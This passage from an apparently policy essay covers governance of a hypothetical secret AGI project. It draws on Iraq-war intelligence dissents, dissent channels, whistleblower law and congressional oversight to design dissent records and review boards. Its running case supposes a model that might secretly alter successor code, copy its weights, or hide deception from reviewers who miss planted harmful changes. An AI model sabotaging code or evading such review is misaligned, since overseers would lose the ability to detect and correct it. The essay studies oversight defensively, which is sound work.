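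The reason for the redaction is plausible, because a description of what makes research faster also shows others how to speed up theirs. But readers had to take METR's estimate largely on trust. A company that cannot change a reviewer's conclusion can still make it harder to defend by redacting the evidence for it. In a classified project almost any evidence would qualify for redaction, so the rules should specify who may read each passage instead of removing it for everyone. The board should always get the full text.

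OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Using several assessors makes it harder for the company to rely on one favorable opinion. The agreed scopes weaken this safeguard, because no assessor may be responsible for a problem outside all four.

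Unlike METR's staff, bank examiners can stay without the bank's consent, but they can still grow too close to the people they examine. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found its examiners too deferential to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. An AGI project could rotate its embedded assessors about every two years, although it would lose some of their knowledge each time.

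### Outside reviewers in the running case

If the director wants to deploy a model in two weeks, a one-off panel like Drell's would report months too late, and new members could wait months for their clearances. JASON might be between summer sessions. Only reviewers who already have clearances, and preferably desks in the building, could help much.

Suppose six embedded assessors have been reading the logs since training began. They repeat the evaluator's main tests and estimate the risk of a serious failure at 2% to 5%. On day 6 they send this to a five-member board of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, along with the evaluator's estimate of 3% and the director's safety case. The board should consider only whether the risk is within the 1% limit. But three members have read the intelligence about the foreign rival and vote for deployment. The other two vote against, so the director falls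 short of a two-thirds majority.

On day 9 the project's security office suspends the clearance of one of the two opponents while it looks into a foreign contact. She can no longer attend, and the director asks for another vote, which goes three to one in favor. If the law requires two-thirds of the members present, the model goes into use on schedule. If it requires four votes regardless of attendance, the director is still one vote short.

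## Putting dissent on the record

When the board member loses her clearance on day 9, the project loses her reasons for voting no unless someone has written them down. The rules about dissent determine whether anyone keeps those reasons, answers them, or sends them to the people in charge.

A right to dissent lets the chief evaluator tell the director that the risk is 3% without losing her job. A duty to record dissent puts her figure, name and reasons in the file, so the director cannot later claim that nobody objected. If he also has a duty to answer, he must write down why he thinks she is wrong. A duty to pass dissent on means everyone who reads the recommendation to deploy the model also reads her objection.

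An organisation can adopt any of these rules without the others. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British experts objected in writing to claims about Iraqi weapons. The British government left the objections out of the paper it published to make its case, and the American paper mentioned only in passing that "some" experts disagreed about one claim.

### The aluminium tubes

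In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. An Army intelligence centre that specialised in conventional weapons advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and were probably for 81-millimetre rockets.

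The agencies had to state a joint view in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which they wrote in about three weeks after senators asked for it. President Bush later appointed a commission to find out why the estimate was wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005, sets out who held which view:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq restarting its nuclear programme? |
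|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| NSA and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No, probably for rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | No, probably for rockets | No, or at most to a limited extent |

So most agencies accepted the centrifuge theory. But neither the NSA nor the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures, had special knowledge of centrifuges. A reader who saw only how many agencies agreed would not have known that the nuclear experts disagreed.

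In a technical note of 13 September, *Iraq* (2002), the US Department of Energy's intelligence office had already accepted that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear programme. Its reasons for agreeing in October included reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave those reports little weight, and the documents behind them turned out to be forgeries. The majority who believed Iraq was reviving its programme therefore included agencies that relied on the tubes and a department that rejected the tubes but relied partly on the uranium reports, which were even weaker evidence. A dissent record should list each party's reasons as well as its vote.

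After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991 and that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for rockets. But the CIA had some reason for suspicion. The group was puzzled that Iraq had ordered such precise tubes abroad while accepting cruder ones from its own factories for the same rockets. It attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of senior officials.

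### What readers saw of the dissents

The drafters put INR's view of the nuclear programme in a box at the end of the estimate's key judgements, where a busy reader could find it. They were less careful with INR's doubts about the African uranium, which appeared in a box on the tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. A White House official later told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate.

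*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that Bush did receive a one-page summary saying that Energy and INR disagreed with the majority about the tubes. The duty to pass on dissent worked at the highest level, but it did not change the decision to go to war.

Recording dissent failed in the public version, a white paper that the CIA released about a week before Congress voted to authorise the war. Few members of Congress read the classified version. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, compared the two texts and found that the white paper did not set out the dissents by Energy, INR and the Air Force, which had disputed a claim about Iraqi drones. Where agencies had disagreed, the white paper generally referred to "most analysts". On the tubes, it added that some specialists thought Iraq probably wanted them for conventional weapons, but it did not identify the agencies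 that disagreed or give their reasons. It also presented judgements as facts. For example, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of certain chemical weapons became "Baghdad has begun renewed production".

The public could not compare the texts until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released excerpts from the estimate. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks every passage the white paper omitted. Fox News' *White House Releases Iraq WMD Report* noted that the State Department's reservations were on the front page of the excerpts.

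Officials could also ignore a dissent they had heard. On 8 September 2002 Rice said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her staff had known for almost a year that the Energy Department's experts seriously doubted this, according to unnamed officials quoted in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a newspaper investigation preserved by PeaceLink.

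After the estimate, the CIA answered the dissenters by telling policymakers that the agencies disagreed but that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". By that reasoning, evidence that the tubes were for rockets counted as evidence of deceit. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the CIA had no good reply to this. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. An AGI project could make the same mistake if it treated a model's good behaviour as proof of safety and its bad behaviour as a harmless quirk of the test. A duty to answer dissent therefore does little good unless the reply addresses the dissenter's strongest evidence.

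The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) shows how hard it is to reconstruct later what evidence existed and who saw it. The White House refused to let the committee see the president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq, so the committee could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgements had reached policymakers properly. Committee staff also had to ask separately for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions. While the staff waited, the agencies reported finding six more volumes that supported those conclusions. Investigators would find this work easier if the original file contained the contrary evidence and a log of who had received it.

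According to a summary in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), the committee also found a "layering effect", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward. A project that bases each model's safety case on the previous model's could lose track of earlier doubts in the same way within three or four models.

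### Whether anyone applied pressure

Both the WMD Commission and the Senate committee reported finding no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgements. The committee's Democrats disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, they saw ample evidence that senior officials had intimidated analysts, while the Republicans noted that no analyst had complained of pressure. Senator John Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, said the CIA's own ombudsman had called the "hammering on analysts" worse than any he had seen in 32 years (PBS, 2004).

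An analyst's denial is fairly weak evidence, because few people will admit to changing a professional judgement to please a superior, and some may not know that they did. But the white paper could have lost most of the dissents without any pressure, because an editor who wants a short, clear public document has a reason to replace two paragraphs of disagreement with "most analysts". The rules must therefore also protect dissent from routine editing.

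### The British dossier

The British government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. Brian Jones ran the Defence Intelligence Staff's branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When he returned from leave six days before publication, his staff told him that parts of the draft went further than the intelligence supported.

The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) reproduces what they wrote. On 19 September Jones told his managers that his branch had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had made chemical weapons agent since 1998, although the branch thought it probably had. The next day his chemical weapons expert wrote that the intelligence he had seen had "NOT established beyond doubt" that production continued. Both also objected to the confident wording of a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes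 of an order. That claim came second-hand from a single source and did not distinguish chemical weapons from biological ones.

Neither man thought that Iraq was harmless. Jones's director, Dr Roper, asked him whether he was saying that Iraq had no such weapons. Jones replied that on balance he thought it did, but he was less sure than the draft implied. He was wrong about the weapons, but he was right that the draft overstated the evidence, and it is more useful for a dissenter to be right about the evidence. If experts could only have recorded a yes or no, Jones would have been listed as agreeing with the dossier.

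His managers overruled him because of a report that he was not allowed to read. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had issued it on 11 September, from a new source on trial, and sent it to very few people. They told Jones's branch that it removed the doubts about chemical weapons production. The chain of reassurance was remarkably thin:

- Roper had not read the report. An MI6 officer had told him about it briefly by telephone, and he understood that his superiors had seen it.
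- Tony Cragg, the deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, had not read it either. He relied on what officials had heard at a meeting.
- Joe French, the chief, had read it but received no further briefing. He expected that the experts would at least know its background.

So the only people in Defence Intelligence who could have judged the report had not seen it, and neither had two of the three managers who relied on it. Cragg did not take the objections to John Scarlett, whose Joint Intelligence Committee approved the dossier, because he thought the drafters already knew that the experts had not seen the report. French saw differences of opinion as a normal part of the process. Jones had a right to dissent and documented his dissent well, but nobody had a clear duty to pass it on.

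MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 after interviewing its supposed source, who denied having supplied the information. In September a parliamentary committee wrote that it had seen the secret intelligence and understood why the managers had relied on it. The committee did not mention the withdrawal, although MI6's chief had told it about this in July, according to the Iraq Inquiry. The Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records that Tony Blair, the prime minister, and Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, learned of the withdrawal only through Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence, which reported in July 2004.

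Butler and the Iraq Inquiry both concluded that the dossier overstated the evidence on chemical weapons production and that MI6 should have let the experts see the report. The UK government accepted this and, in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), announced a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary, a nominated officer to hear dissent from Defence Intelligence staff, and a permanent team to challenge the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. The committee also began describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence in a box on the front page of each assessment. A busy minister is more likely to notice that box than a separate memo, and an editor is less likely to remove it by accident.

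### Why compartments are the biggest danger

Jones's managers rejected his objection by citing a document they kept from him, so he could not reply. This is especially dangerous in a secret AI project because the work may be divided into many compartments from the start, and the director or his security office will decide who has access to them.

Suppose the director in the running case tells the evaluator that a team in another compartment has examined the model's internal workings and found no sign of deception. He says the team's report would bring her 3% estimate down to 0.5%, but she isn't cleared to read it. He may believe this. But methods for looking inside models are new and their results are easy to misread, and she may be one of the few people who could find a mistake in the report.

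If there is a probability *p* that the hidden report would survive her scrutiny, the risk is

*p* × 0.5% + (1 − *p*) × 3%

With *p* at 0.6, the risk is 1.5%, still above the 1% limit. The director could rely on the report only if it were at least 80% likely to hold up. A new method that no outside expert had checked might not deserve that much confidence, and MI6's untested source certainly did not.

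The project could bar anyone from using evidence to overrule a technical dissent until the dissenter, or another expert she accepts, has read that evidence. If security made that impossible, the decision-maker would have to treat the objection as unanswered. The director could still go ahead if he had the authority, but he would have to say that he was accepting a 3% risk.

The security service would object that any employee could then get into a compartment by disagreeing with something. The rule should therefore cover only people whose job is to assess the model, and only the evidence the director cites. The director can keep the rest of the compartment closed by not relying on it.

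A related rule would have helped ministers in 2003: if a manager overrules a dissent because of a report that is later withdrawn, everyone who read the original decision should be told of the withdrawal within days. In an AGI project, the model might still be running because of that report.

### Dissent channels in three agencies

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send classified objections to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who are supposed to reply substantively, usually within two months. In April 1971, the consul general in Dacca, Archer Blood, forwarded his staff's protest against American silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon did not change his policy, and Blood lost his post.

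On 13 July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. When a House committee asked for the cable, Blinken resisted for months, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if Congress could read their messages. In 2023, under threat of a contempt vote, he let committee members read it with the names removed.

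Confidentiality makes people franker, but it also lets a secretary answer a warning privately and then carry on. Removing the names was a sensible compromise in that dispute, and a project could agree in advance to do the same.

The Dissent Channel's rules are in the department's own manual, so a secretary can change much of how it works without asking Congress. Leaders can also discourage its use without changing the rules, by leaving diplomats unsure what a dissent will do to their careers. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. In 2025 the department added "fidelity" to the qualities it considers when promoting diplomats.

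Policy disagreements rarely have a correct answer that a panel could find, but technical ones sometimes do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more demanding process for technical disagreements. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". According to Hastings-Woodhouse, three people review it, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the decision. She calls this a resolution mechanism, because the agency has to settle the question.

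In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. A panel examined his argument in detail and rejected it. He appealed and lost in September 2014, and the commission published the file. Peck got a reasoned answer that outside engineers could check, but he waited more than a year for it, and the plant kept running throughout. A project that wanted to deploy a model in two weeks would need a panel that could meet within days and a rule that deployment waits for the panel's decision.

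The intelligence agencies also have an ombudsman for analysts who think politics has distorted their work. The 2004 intelligence reform law requires the Director of National Intelligence to appoint one. The ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate, and start an inquiry, but cannot change an assessment.

The best-known inquiry concerned foreign interference in the 2020 presidential election. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, found that officials had delayed or distorted some of the analysis for political reasons. He also found that analysts had applied different standards to Russia and China, partly because some of them disliked the administration's China policy. His criticism of both groups makes the report more credible. But he sent it to senators in January 2021, two months after the election, too late to help anyone judge the threat. An ombudsman can detect a pattern of pressure over a year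 but is much less useful for stopping a particular deployment.

### A channel for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse would model an AGI project's dissent channel on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. It would be open to contractors as well as government employees, which matters because many of the best researchers would probably still work for companies. Members of the internal audit team would form the panel that hears each dissent. Dissenters who feared retaliation could remain anonymous and have a surrogate argue their case.

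The stand-in is a good idea, since retaliation has sometimes happened at agencies that formally ban it. But anonymity may be hard to maintain. If only six people have read a model's overnight logs, an objection that quotes the logs has six possible authors. A stand-in who leaves out the identifying details may also leave out the evidence. The project could let the stand-in and one panel member know the dissenter's name, so that someone can check her evidence privately and ask her follow-up questions.

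The panel members would also need protection. If they work for the director, he can still influence how they judge the dissenter's argument. At least one of the three should come from outside the project, and the dissenter should be able to reject one of the others.

In a separate part of the same blueprint, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of CRITIC, the American government's system for urgent warnings since 1959, for reports of dangerous AI abilities. This version, perhaps run by the NSA, would help to pass a dissent on. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a warning, and the NSA delivered it to all the recipients at once.

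Simultaneous delivery would suit serious technical dissents too, because no manager could hold one back while deciding whether it was important. The British objections never got past managers who sincerely believed they had dealt with them. But the NSA would be a questionable operator, since it may want to use the model. The inspector general's office would be a better choice, if it had the equipment.

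There should also be a limit on which dissents go to the president. A president who received every disagreement between engineers would soon stop reading them. A reasonable rule would be to forward any dissent from an assessor who believes the project is about to exceed its risk limit.

### Protection from retaliation

Most federal employees who report wrongdoing can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, but it does not cover the intelligence agencies. A separate law forbids reprisals against employees of those agencies, and since 2018 against their contractors, for reporting through approved routes, such as an inspector general or the urgent concern procedure. Congress left enforcement to the president. Someone who has exhausted her agency's own process can ask for a review by three inspectors general, who can only recommend a remedy. The law also forbids managers from revoking a clearance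 in reprisal, but a security office can usually offer another reason, and judges are reluctant to question it.

Contractors in most other agencies have had protection since 2013, first under a pilot scheme that Congress made permanent in 2016. A researcher's rights could therefore depend on who paid her and whether the project belonged to the Energy Department or an intelligence agency, and she might not find out which law applied until she had lost her job.

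It is also unclear whether using a dissent channel counts as protected whistleblowing. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees, has called the question "untested". The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants Congress to settle it by naming dissent channels in the law, which would be a simple and useful change.

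The hardest problem is what a dissenter has to show. Apart from reports of lawbreaking, waste and abuse, these laws mainly protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, had lost her job after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. She won her job back in 2011.

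Chambers could point to particular roads and too few patrols, but the evaluator in the running case would have a much harder time. The harm she fears could be enormous, but she thinks it is only 3% likely, and she cannot say when it would happen or whom it would hurt. A lawyer for the project could call her fear speculative, and other experts would agree with him.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard fits uncertain risks much better, but it is very broad. It could protect an employee who published the project's secrets in the reasonable belief that this would slow the project down and make everyone safer. Congress could use the broad standard for disclosures to cleared recipients, such as the board, the inspector general and the intelligence committees, and keep a stricter one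 for all other disclosures.

Making the project's 1% limit a binding rule would also help the evaluator. The same laws protect people who report a breach of a law, rule or regulation, so she could report that the director was about to break the limit without having to prove that 3% was a substantial danger.

Recent AI legislation has mostly kept the old wording. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI-related lawbreaking, security flaws, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger". They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers. It requires those developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who files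 a report.

The monthly update is worth copying because it gives the dissenter evidence that someone is dealing with her concern. But both measures apply to companies. They might help a company's employee who worked on a national project, but that help would end if her lawyer asked the court for classified test results.

### A dissent record for the running case

The chief evaluator could complete a record like this on day 2. It should fit on two pages so that the people who make the decision will read it.

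| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Deploy the model internally on day 14 to write research code |
| **Prevailing view** | The director considers the risk acceptable because human reviewers will catch harmful changes |
| **Dissenter** | Chief evaluator (or a stand-in, with the name held by one panel member) |
| **Objection** | The chance of a serious failure is 3%, three times the limit |
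| **Range** | 1.5% to 6% |
| **Breakdown** | Secretly altered successor code 2.2%; copied weights 0.5%; everything else 0.3% |
| **Main evidence** | Reviewers missed 7 of 20 harmful changes that the challenge team planted |
| **Evidence against the dissent** | The model made no harmful changes of its own during testing |
| **Evidence not seen** | Logs from three nights; the report on the model's internal workings |
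| **What would change her mind** | Reviewers catch all of 100 new planted changes |
| **If she is right** | The fault may pass to the next model before anyone notices |
| **Use she would accept** | Writing testing tools, with no network connection (risk 0.5%) |
| **Reply** | The director's written answer to the main evidence, signed, by day 5 |
| **Sentence for every summary** | "The chief evaluator puts the risk at 3%, against a limit of 1%." |
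| **Delivery** | Board, department head, inspector general and intelligence committees, with the time each received it |
| **Review** | Day 90, or at once if anyone withdraws evidence used in the reply |

She can justify the demand for 100 planted changes. Copied weights and other failures already account for 0.8%, so the risk from altered code would have to fall from 2.2% to 0.2%, about one-eleventh of its current level. The reviewers missed 35% of the planted changes. If the risk falls in proportion to the share they miss, they could miss only about 3%. Reviewers who miss 3% would catch all 100 changes only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that they miss fewer than 3%. It would not be conclusive, because a deceptive model might hide its changes better than the challenge team did.

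Jones could have named the MI6 report in the field for unseen evidence, and his managers would have had to say whether they had read it, which would have exposed the weakness in the British decision. The sentence for summaries addresses what happened to the American dissents. It has to appear wherever the recommendation does, including in a one-page note for the president, though anyone may shorten the rest of the record.

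A dissenter could abuse the form by objecting to everything, so that she is on record as having warned about whatever goes wrong. The risk estimate and the review date discourage this. If she filed 40 objections with a risk of 50% each and only two of the feared failures happened, the board would learn to discount her warnings. The board would have too few cases to judge her estimates for rare catastrophes, so it should also ask her to forecast smaller things, such as how many planted changes the reviewers will miss next time.

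On day 5 the director replies that the secret report on the model's internal workings answers her objection. She has not read it, so her objection remains unanswered. He can give her access to the compartment, accept the narrower use, or sign a statement that he is deploying the model at three times the permitted risk.

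## Access for the legislature

Everyone who has handled the evaluator's dissent so far either works for the executive branch or needs its permission to enter the building. A president who wants the model in use can overrule most of these people, replace many of them and bar the rest from the building, but can't dismiss members of Congress.

### What only a legislature can do

Congress's strongest power is over money. The government may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and Congress passes most defence funding a year at a time. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to change a law over the president's veto, but either house can cut off a project's money by refusing to pass the next funding bill.

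This power is weaker if a project already has several years' funding, as it would under the multiyear contracts that the US-China commission recommended in 2024. Officials can also look for money elsewhere. After Congress barred aid to rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, White House staff secretly funded them with profits from arms sales to Iran. The scheme became public in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales.

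Committees can compel people to testify, and lying to them is a crime. But an official with the president's support can delay testifying for a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. Pressure over a nomination can work much faster. In February 2013 the Obama administration let the Senate Intelligence Committee read secret legal memos on killing an American citizen by drone, the day before the committee questioned John Brennan, the nominee to run the CIA.

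Congress can also protect other overseers in ways that an inspector general or a cleared reviewer cannot. It twice helped JASON survive the loss of its contract, and it restored the nuclear safety board's access to weapons plants.

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, so they have none for a security office to suspend. They also have legal protection for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held the following year that prosecutors could not question him about the reading. Any of the 535 members could abuse this protection, though each house can punish its own.

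Congressional staff, unlike members, need security clearances, which the executive branch grants. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. One of them was advising Senator Adam Schiff, a prominent critic of the president, on national security.

### Four levels of notice

American law has several rules about what the executive branch must tell Congress, and the number of people who hear varies greatly.

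| Level | Who hears | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full committee notice | All members of the two intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, including significant planned ones | Agencies may hold back details to protect sources, methods and "exceptionally sensitive matters" |
| Gang of Eight | Party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the intelligence committees | Covert actions in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" | Members usually can't consult their staff |
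| Special access programme | The armed services committees and the defence appropriators | 30 days before a programme starts, then once a year | A report may give little more than a cost and a short description |
| Waived special access programme | The senior member from each party on those committees, usually eight people | The defence secretary decides that normal reporting would harm national security | Briefings are usually oral, and other members may not know the programme exists |

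The intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The Gang of Eight rule is an exception for covert action, which means operations to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president can sometimes delay even notice to the Gang of Eight, as long as he informs Congress "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define in days. In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA director not to notify Congress, which remained uninformed for ten months.

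Congress tried to tighten these rules in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2010), the White House budget office opposed several of the proposals, including some on notification, and a veto was possible. The compromise that became law lets the president keep limiting notice to the Gang of Eight, but he must give written reasons. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, he must either share the notice with them or explain why not.

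None of these rules fits an AGI project well. Training a model isn't obviously an intelligence activity and certainly isn't a covert action. If the Pentagon ran the project, the rules for special access programmes would probably apply, but they mainly cover starting a programme. The director could notify Congress, wait 30 days, and then train a model, deploy it internally and connect it to a second network before the next annual report was due.

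### The Manhattan Project

The government spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb during World War II, and very few legislators knew what the money was for. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how officials hid the requests in the budgets of several agencies. The four chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations and military affairs committees passed the requests and served as an informal joint committee. In 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, also briefed a few party leaders.

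Two members who had not been told the secret came close to discovering it. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked in June 1943 about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was part of an important secret project, and Truman dropped the question. He didn't get a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April 1945, when he had been president for 13 days. Representative Albert Engel threatened to ask about the spending on the House floor early in 1945. The Army took him and four colleagues to Oak Ridge, and they came back satisfied.

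The arrangement kept the bomb secret and secured its funding, but it was almost worthless as a check on the project, because the few informed members had no scientists of their own and nothing to compare the Army's account with. Engel's colleagues could see that the government had built enormous factories, but they could not have judged whether the factories were safe or whether Germany was still a serious rival.

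### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee was the strongest oversight body Congress has ever had for a secret technology. It had nine members from each house, and no more than five of each nine could be from one party.

The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and could not easily ignore this duty because it came from a statute rather than a congressional resolution. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and ordered every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

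The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could hire as many experts as it thought necessary. It employed about 20 people at a time, while most committees were allowed four professionals and six clerks. Members could join without giving up a seat on another committee, so they tended to stay for years and learn the subject. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee. When the two houses passed different versions of a bill, the committee's own members settled the differences.

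The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had much better access than ordinary committees. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Senator Stuart Symington served for 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee also insisted on information while the Atomic Energy Commission was still deciding. From 1951, some proposals, such as sharing nuclear data with another country, had to wait before the committee for 30 days.

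Officials who resisted the committee could damage their careers. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953, withheld information he considered confidential advice to the president. He fought bitterly with Senator Clinton Anderson over this and turned down a second term in 1958. When President Eisenhower then nominated Strauss as commerce secretary, Anderson led the opposition and the Senate rejected him. Strauss's successor at the commission, John McCone, had to assure the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

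Admirers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, the survival of the first nuclear submarine despite hostile admirals, and most of the civilian nuclear power programme, all of which were decisions to build more. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal concluded in a 1961 study of the committee that its essential feature was its "positive sense of mission". It often pushed a cautious commission to expand and ignored the president's budget ceilings when they got in the way.

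In 1949 Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's outside advisers, led by Oppenheimer. Four years later William Borden, who had just left as the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to the inquiry that ended with Oppenheimer losing his clearance.

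By the 1970s critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and they saw the same conflict in Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1972, at public hearings that outside critics had fought for, government laboratory engineers revealed their doubts about emergency cooling in reactors. The joint committee had the staff and the legal right to uncover those doubts earlier. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

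The committee's monopoly made its bias worse. Other members of Congress knew little about the subject, couldn't see the secret data and usually had only one bill to consider. An AGI committee with the same powers might urge the director to go faster than planned, particularly if its members had data centres in their states. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting how long members serve on the committee and by showing the same evidence to a second committee that has no part in funding the project.

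In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. It was part of a history that the joint committee's staff had written to show that the programme had moved too slowly. Legislators and their staff can be careless with secrets, though the person who lost these papers was one of the programme's own scientists.

### The 2002 Iraq estimate

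Congress had wide access to the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq and made little use of it. Every senator could read the classified text, including the dissents about the aluminium tubes. The estimate was more than 90 pages long and reached Congress about ten days before the Senate voted to authorise the war. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that, according to the aides who kept the document, no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

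Members of Congress had to go to a secure room to read the full 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, and most of their personal staff lacked the clearance to read it for them. Many members relied on administration briefings instead. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the full estimate, saw that the public version had left out much of the doubt, and voted against the war.

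Wide access can be useful even if few members read closely, because one careful reader may be enough to raise an alarm. Suppose each member with access has a 6% chance of reading a long document properly, independently of the others. With 100 members, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. With eight, it is 39%. If the eight are leaders, the chance for each may be higher than 6% because they are more conscientious than the average senator, or lower because they are busier.

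Graham had read the classified document but could not tell the public what it said. He got the CIA to declassify some passages only a few days before the vote, too late to change many minds. A legislator in his position needs time and a legal way to tell colleagues exactly what worries him.

### The Rockefeller letter

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international communications without a court order. His administration briefed only a small group of congressional leaders. Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, but UPI (2005) reported that, according to his staff, nobody briefed him on the programme until 17 July.

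He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's safe.

The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. According to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, Bush and his advisers then suggested that it had been fully vetted in a series of congressional briefings, and some Democrats replied that they had never approved it. Rockefeller released his letter. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been powerless to act, arguing that a senator has plenty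 of ways to influence the executive branch.

Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have demanded another meeting, threatened the NSA's budget or gone to the Senate's leaders. But he would have had to act without knowing whether his worry was sound, and without explaining it to anyone outside the group. Lawyers who could study the programme did find a serious problem. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of it as legal, and Bush changed it after several of them prepared to resign.

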